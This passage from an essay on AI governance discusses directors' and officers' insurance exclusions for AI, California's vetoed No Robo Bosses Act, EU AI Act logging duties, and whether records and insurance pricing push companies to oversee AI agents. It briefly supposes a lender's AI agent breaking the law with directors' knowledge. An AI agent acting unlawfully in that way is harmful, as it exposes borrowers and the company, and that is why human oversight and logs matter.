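Directors have their own insurance, known as directors' and officers' (D&O) cover, which pays for their legal defence and for settlements. It matters especially in derivative suits, because a Delaware company generally can't reimburse its directors for money they owe the company.

In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced what it calls an absolute AI exclusion for D&O, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies, according to Carrier Management (2026). If the lender's directors had a policy with such an exclusion and a shareholder sued them over the loan agent, the insurer could refuse to pay even their legal fees.

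An AI exclusion in a directors' and officers' (D&O) policy would mostly hurt directors who had done nothing seriously wrong. Oversight claims usually fail, so the main expense is the legal defence. D&O policies already commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing once a court has established it, so directors who knowingly let an AI agent break the law could lose their cover even without an AI exclusion.

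Bloomberg Government's *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* (2025) warns of broad AI exclusions in every kind of cover. According to Carrier Management, customers' resistance may decide how many insurers adopt them. Before the policy renews, directors could ask their broker to compare the exclusions with the company's AI inventory and identify which systems would leave them without cover. For many boards, this may be the first time anyone outside the company has asked to see the inventory.

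### Paperwork, records and prices

Critics usually object that these checks produce little besides documents. When Newsom vetoed an earlier version of the No Robo Bosses Act in 2025, he complained that its "unfocused notification requirements" would burden businesses using harmless tools (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). New York's experience partly supports him, and Colorado's legislature seems to have shared his concern.

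Defenders of the rules reply that records limit what a company can later deny. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written by an adviser to deployers before the EU's delay, argues that a company will have to show how it uses, monitors and logs each system. It finds that many deployers still regard this as the vendor's job. Requiring a company to keep logs and name an overseer will at least make it notice if it has neither.

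The reply is convincing for records that managers can't easily shape, such as an agent's own logs, a refused borrower's request for review or an anonymous warning from an engineer. It is much weaker for a framework or policy that a company writes about itself, because the company can improve the document without changing the system.

The argument about price is less convincing so far. The EU's fines are large but a year or more away, and those in Illinois are tiny for the companies concerned. Insurers could do more, but an absolute exclusion applies equally to companies with and without an hourly stop. Carrier Management reports that some insurers may instead cover AI risks for an extra premium. Only those insurers would have a reason to ask whether the stop works.
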